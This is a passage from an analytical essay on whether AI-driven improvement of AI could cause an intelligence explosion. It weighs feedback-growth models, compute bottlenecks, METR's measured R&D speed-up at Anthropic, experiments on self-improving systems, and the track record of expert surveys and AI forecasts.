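| Second | 99% | 10 | 69 hours |
| Third | 99.9% | 1 | 693 hours |

Progress across the same models can be described as almost stopped, exponential or linear, depending on the measure. Their success rate on one-hour tasks rose by 9 percentage points in the first step, from 90% to 99%, but by only 0.9 points in the second, to 99.9%. Their time horizon is growing tenfold a year. The number of nines in their success rate is rising steadily, from one to two to three.

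Which one matters depends on the work. Someone who needs a result to be right 99 times in 100 could trust the first model only with tasks of about six minutes or less, even though its 50 percent horizon is over six hours. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

A machine's time horizon could even become infinite while its other abilities lag. Cotra points out that people usually divide a project lasting months into smaller pieces. If a machine could do this for any project and correct its own mistakes along the way, its chance of success might stay above 50 percent however long the project was. Because the horizon is defined as the length at which the machine succeeds half the time, it would then be infinite by definition, much as von Foerster's infinity came from his equation. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way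 will fully work, because it helps if everyone on a project understands the whole of it. Even if it did work for software, the machine might still be a poor judge of which projects were worth starting.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

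Changing the scale doesn't change which of two systems is better at a task, or whether a system does the task as well as a person. The finding that machines have overtaken people at solving open mathematical problems therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but a claim that ability is accelerating does. Anyone who makes that claim has to say what they are measuring and why equal steps on the scale are equally important. Even then, the measurements wouldn't show that AI was driving its own improvement, because scores could accelerate in the same way if people made every advance using more money and chips.

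## Whether AI that improves AI would set off an explosion

The simplest argument for an explosion is Solomonoff's from 1985, in which machines take over the work of making computers faster. He assumed that every doubling of speed needs the same amount of work, which makes speed reach infinity after four years. Economists and AI researchers have since replaced that assumption with measurable quantities, and in 2026 they began to get rough estimates of them.

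### An equation for the feedback

Many models of the process use one equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is the ability of AI systems, k is a constant that sets the initial speed, and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and ability grows linearly. If r is 1, AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

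Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Solomonoff's r is 2, so each doubling takes half as long. The table shows the effect of other values of r if the first doubling took two years.

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Increase after 100 years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 150 years | 470-fold | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.1 years | 28 years | 4 million-fold | Never |
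| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 10¹⁵-fold | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 15 years | – | After 30 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years | – | After 4 years |

When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, and Cunningham and colleagues describe such growth as fizzling out. But with an r of 0.9, ability would still rise 4 million-fold in a century if nothing else stopped it. Early on, an r of 0.9 is also hard to tell apart from an r of 1.1, because the second doubling comes only about three months sooner with the higher r.

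### Harder ideas and more researchers

To estimate r, one has to know what research yields. Many recent models start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which works like this:

1. More researchers make more progress, but twice as many make less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work. Doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1.
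2. Each advance makes the next one harder, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. When technology becomes twice as good, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.
3. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down. It stays at a steady percentage only if the number of researchers keeps rising, as it did in the chip industry.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that A measures how efficiently they run. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the added difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Ord shows that r is then 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth is hyperbolic only in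 the first.

Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

Thorstad bases his main doubt about growth on the same effect that β describes. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are shrewder and live deeper. In one of his examples, developed nations raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. He accepts that machines would cope better than people with the growing mass of knowledge researchers must master. But he argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher,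 so using machines won't remove it.

He is right about that, but his examples show only that β is above zero. To rule out an explosion, he would have to show that β is at least as large as λ. When growth is steady in Jones's model, λ divided by β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Thorstad's own figures for chips, an eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years, mean that effort grew about 7 percent a year while transistor density grew about 35 percent. That makes λ four or five times as large as β. If machines had done the research, and if their number had risen in step with transistor density, the feedback would have been easily strong enough for hyperbolic growth. (Someone would still have had to build the factories.)

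The ratio is less favourable for AI methods. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, which is the threshold for an explosion.

Bostrom describes the same contest less formally. He takes AI's rate of improvement to be the design effort spent improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. He expects recalcitrance to be low at important moments. For instance, once engineers have a working emulation of one brain, they could quickly simplify it to run faster or emulate other people with different skills. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but says Bostrom gives no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

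Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. AI systems may write code quickly, but better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient. A lasting bottleneck would stop progress from continually accelerating, but it wouldn't limit how far progress could eventually go, and progress could still be much faster than it is today.

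Thorstad's other objection is that physical limits eventually stop any growth. They do, but a machine far more intelligent than people may be possible well within those limits, and nobody knows where the practical limits on intelligence lie. Thorstad doesn't claim that these obstacles make an explosion impossible, but in 2024 supporters of the idea had very few measurements to counter his objections.

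### Whether AI researchers would run out of chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, but the argument for a labour explosion assumes that research needs only researchers. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each has a thousandth as much compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that how much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and intellectual work. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Growth can then explode if λ is large enough compared with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. An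 explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If its relative price halves and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. From 27 yearly observations, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

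But AI models also grew, so a useful experiment needed more compute than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace it with researchers. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

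Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method depends only on changes over time. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that companies could run as many large experiments in 2014 as in 2024. The more favourable estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical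 value of 1.

### A threshold of 15 percent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. They asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in the number of people, the supply of chips or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and point out that AI doing all the research wouldn't be enough to guarantee it.

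Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

1. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. They put it at 1.
2. The response of ability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. Raising efficiency by 1 percent adds about 0.065 points, so a tenfold rise adds about 15.
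3. The response of research to ability is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index. They found almost no direct evidence for this one.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is above 1. With their values, the first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

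Cunningham and colleagues guessed the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assumed that AI did not speed up engineers then, because studies at the time did not clearly show that it did. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. A rise of 15 percent a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

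This number is analogous to k in a nuclear chain reaction. At 9 percent, an extra point of ability produces enough research to add a little under 0.6 of a point, which in turn adds about 0.3, and so on. The gains shrink until the process dies down, for a total of about 2.4 points including the original. At 15 percent, each point would produce roughly one more.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of its weaknesses suggest that the true figure is lower. They think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. The speed-up also describes only how much faster people work, and people are only one input to research. If their work and compute each count for half of research effort, people who work four times as fast only double the effort, and the figure drops to about 4 percent a point.

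On the other hand, the 9 percent figure could understate the current return, because it is an average over about 16 months of progress and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and some estimates are higher. If research inputs still tripled each year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would lower the threshold to about 9 percent and a tenfold gain would lower it to about 7 percent. The same estimate of 9 percent would meet the first threshold and exceed the second. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six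 months. The loop may therefore be within a factor of two or three of the critical value, but the calculation can't reliably show whether it is above or below.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. AI might be good at improving only some of the steps in building a model. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. And if training requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. They also think AI's progress could accelerate on tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, while remaining slower elsewhere, because the loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI.

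Their main calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI earns. That revenue pays for more chips, which allow better AI. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, but it could keep progress accelerating even if better methods alone would not.

### Measured speed-ups

A more direct approach is to check whether progress inside an AI company has sped up. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

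METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

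The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and says the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

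If the pace of progress has really doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If each used to supply half and compute is growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas that have become harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

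The agreement between the two figures is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the first number change the last one a lot. The same calculation gives researchers about three times as fast for a 1.4-fold acceleration and 23 times as fast for a 2.9-fold acceleration, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. In a METR survey in 2026, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. That is far below what Anthropic's staff report, though Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice with them.

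The staff's estimates rose from four to twelve as newer models came into use. Taken at face value, that rise would exceed 15 percent per point if the newer models scored less than about eight points higher than the older ones. Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate before METR's assessment, so they could not account for this rise.

Other measures point to a real but uncertain effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code isn't the same as more progress, especially when AI writes it with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions from the same source, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Google DeepMind's AI agent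 AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent, a small effect but one with a clearer meaning.

METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But it covers one company over about a year, during which the company also bought more chips and hired more people. A single large change, such as engineers learning to rely on coding agents, could double the pace once without leading to further doublings. In an explosion, the pace would double again in less time. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, but that assumes further doublings, which nobody has yet observed.

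### Systems that rewrite themselves

In November 2025, El Louadi objected in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". In every experiment designed to test for it, he wrote, the system made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He added that people, not AI systems, came up with every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025.

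Some of his supporting evidence is weak. He presents a smooth line of falling prediction error as proof that progress had no turning point. But he calculated that line from the growth of compute, using a scaling law, so it would have been smooth even if AI had been speeding up its own development. He also notes that yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

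His main claim has held up better. Liu, Feng and colleagues surveyed the research on self-improving systems a year later in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026). Many systems now rewrite their own code, choose their own training tasks or record which changes worked, but in most of them people still set some outer part of the process, such as the rules for accepting a change. Liu and colleagues stress that a system may get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself, and an explosion needs the second kind of gain.

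A few researchers have tested for that kind of gain directly. They let an old and a new version of the improver work on the same starting system with equal resources, and see which achieves more. In one test, a system called MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second round with an updated improver and 4.9 points without the update. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The system had become better at improving itself, and it kept improving for longer than El Louadi's one or two cycles. But the gains shrank from round to round both with and without the updates, and the comparison did not count the resources used to produce the update.

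Another system, AIDE², rewrote a research agent, and its developers then tried one of the resulting agents in place of the original improver. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two finished with nearly the same scores, 0.780 and 0.782. So the evidence up to November 2026 includes limited self-improvement under controlled conditions, but no system that has improved itself at a steady or rising rate without people. These experiments are small by AI companies' standards, and their shrinking gains are weak evidence of what a company could achieve by using AI to design and train entirely new models.

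### Generation time

A new model takes months to train, but the equations with A and r treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in ability went straight back into research. Ord argues that this makes infinity look too easy to reach. AI systems improve in rounds, with each system helping to build its successor, and the time one round takes is called the generation time.

If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years. Each of them can raise ability by only a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end, however large the gains. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord proves that this happens under two conditions, and only if both hold:

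1. The generation times shrink fast enough for all of them together to add up to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together, grow without limit.

Solomonoff's model satisfies the first condition, because its rounds, each half as long as the last, add up to four years. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years, but the total has no upper limit, so growth never reaches infinity. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can even shrink from round to round, provided they don't shrink too fast.

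Growth can therefore accelerate forever without a mathematical singularity. If each generation took a year and squared the ability of the one before, ability would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It would double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time would halve every year, but ability would still be finite at every date.

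Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes without a better underlying model. Developing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the course he describes as plausible, growth is at first exponential at a human pace, then accelerates as machines take over and generation times fall. When generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and ability eventually levels off.

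A lower limit on generation time would prevent ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but would still allow fast progress. If the limit were one month and each generation doubled the ability of the last, ability would grow 4,096-fold a year. Since the Singularity doesn't require infinite ability, Ord's theorem counts much less against predictions of a very steep curve than against predictions of a vertical one.

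The theorem also limits what researchers can learn from measurements, because both conditions concern infinitely many rounds and only finitely many can ever be observed. If ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, many economic models would imply a singularity, because in those models any growth faster than exponential leads to one. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would be about 300 times as great after a year and would never become infinite. A loop that looks too weak to cause an explosion today could also strengthen later. Ord concludes that no set of measurements over a finite period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the equation.

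This applies to the 15 percent threshold as well. Ord still thinks that whether a result falls above or below such a threshold is evidence for or against an explosion, but he considers it limited evidence, especially near the threshold, where small errors change the answer. He would also watch whether the feedback is getting stronger and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report those times.

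Research could also become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, the progress in AI that people alone would have made over the next century would take about ten years.

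## Predictions and expert opinion as evidence

No set of measurements can settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, so many people rely on expert judgment. An expert's forecast can add to the evidence if the expert has seen something others haven't, such as an unreleased model, or is better at interpreting what everyone has seen. Otherwise, it adds nothing for a reader who has already looked at the same trends.

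### When researchers expect human-level AI

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that 17 percent chose 20 years, 19 percent chose 50 and 25 percent chose more than 50. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a similar question. Forty-one percent thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they would never do so.

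In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to a survey on when machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on building general intelligence and might be expected to favour early dates. Those 72 gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance, only ten years earlier than the most cited authors. A group from a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom doubted claims of easy progress, gave 2048.

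Later surveys reached more people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two further rounds in 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a similar survey from 2019. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

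| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | a standing panel of experts | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

The rows don't all describe the same event. Respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys estimated when machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, and those in the 2019 survey estimated when machines would do every or almost every task that people could do at the time. Both tests are stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which probably explains some of the later dates. The 2026 panel considered AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost.

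Müller and Bostrom remark that forecasts tend to place human-level AI "25 years or so" away, regardless of when they are made. The table only partly fits this pattern. Between 2016 and 2022 the predicted date hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, which Grace's team ran less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

The median expert's date of 2050 also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen moves the date for an even chance back to about 2057.

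### How much the wording matters

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The first group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Unlike the first group, they also weren't told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

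A smaller change in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of it by certain fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published date depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

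These effects are larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still informative because both surveys used the same questions, but the particular year deserves little weight. Even the claim about a century depends on the wording, because 2116 falls just after the 2112 deadline that Bringsjord and colleagues set, while 2047 falls well before it.

### What researchers say about an explosion

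Most of these researchers expect human-level AI within a century. Far fewer expect an intelligence explosion. In 2023 some of them considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the 299 answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
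|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

So 29 percent thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 47 percent thought the opposite.

Other respondents estimated how soon after human-level AI there would be machines vastly better than people at all professions. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Combined with an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, this implies at least a 30 percent chance of such machines by 2077. But thirty years is long enough for ordinary research to produce them without an intelligence explosion. Machines that were only "vastly cheaper" than people also met the question's definition, so a machine no more intelligent than a person could qualify.

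Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass everyone in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level. People from the general intelligence conference gave a 90 percent chance, while the most cited authors gave 50 percent. The groups disagreed much less about human-level AI.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when and how fast it would happen. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies. The sample favours people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and they found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on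 subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Many similar predictions followed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed had looked about as far ahead as those whose dates were still to come. Experts and non-experts also gave similar dates, and the collection gave no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

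Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. The language models of 2023 could not yet do most of a professional's work, so on a plain reading he was wrong. A looser reading of "means" could make him right, since the Transformer design behind the much stronger systems of 2026 already existed. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which has not yet passed.

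Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated only about 42 percent true or weakly true. Of the predictions for 2019, they rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false. His twenty-year predictions were thus much less accurate than his ten-year ones. But most of these predictions concerned particular products and habits, and could fail even if his broader forecast succeeds. He also predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, which seemed absurd to many people then but no longer does.

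Sceptics' predictions have been no more accurate. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Within about four years, machines could do the tasks that Bringsjord had said in 2022 were beyond them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the recent advances in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

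Most AI researchers also failed to predict those advances. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, found by its AI agents. Grace's respondents also got the order of advances wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems.

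Many recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though this was five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours by 2030. According to the estimate Naam used, the leading models had passed 26 hours by September.

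According to Todd, superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. He says he underestimated it too. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on optimists. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as failures. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code by then. The ledger counts a forecast as wrong if it misses its deadline, whereas Todd treats one that comes true a year late as nearly right. Todd's standard is more relevant to a claim about a century,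 but some forecasts missed by years. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, and hospitals still employ them ten years later.

A few forecasts of near-term AI progress have been close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027 and made many numerical predictions for the period before it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on one year's benchmarks is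 some support for their view of the trend, but it doesn't test whether the trend will lead to human-level AI.

### Current forecasts

In 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. A year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed. This estimate strongly influenced Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4 percent chance, even on its most aggressive settings, of a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's report.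 The surprise is a reason both to change the forecast and to trust the model less.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same week. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put his median date for full automation at 2040.

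Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast can be consistent with Erdil's because the two concern different events. Someone who thinks such an AI would have a one-in-three chance of setting off an explosion in time can accept both figures, since a third of 60 percent is 20 percent.

Patel's and Erdil's estimates of when machines will match people at nearly everything differ by about ten years, and both fall well within the century. They disagree much more about the next few years, mainly over how much improvements in AI will speed up AI research.

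### Whether forecasters have separate evidence

A large survey measures opinion precisely, but it may not say much about the future. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of n forecasts is then only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With 2,778 researchers and a correlation of 0.1, this is about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Nobody can measure the correlation for human-level AI until the errors are known, but it is probably substantial, because researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks.

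Lifland and colleagues, who changed their forecasts in November 2026, call METR's report the biggest single influence on the new ones. Patel changed his forecast the same month and gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. A reader who has already taken the report and the progress in mathematics into account should not change their own forecast much further because these forecasters changed theirs.

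Factors other than evidence also shape forecasts. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, although both groups publish at the same conferences. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society mostly reflect different views of history and technological change. If so, AI researchers' technical knowledge is only part of the relevant expertise.

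Staff at AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, because they work with unreleased models. That could explain why the academics in Field's interviews were more sceptical, but another possible explanation is that people who expect great things of AI are more likely to join an AI company. Staff also have a financial interest in their company's success. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations.

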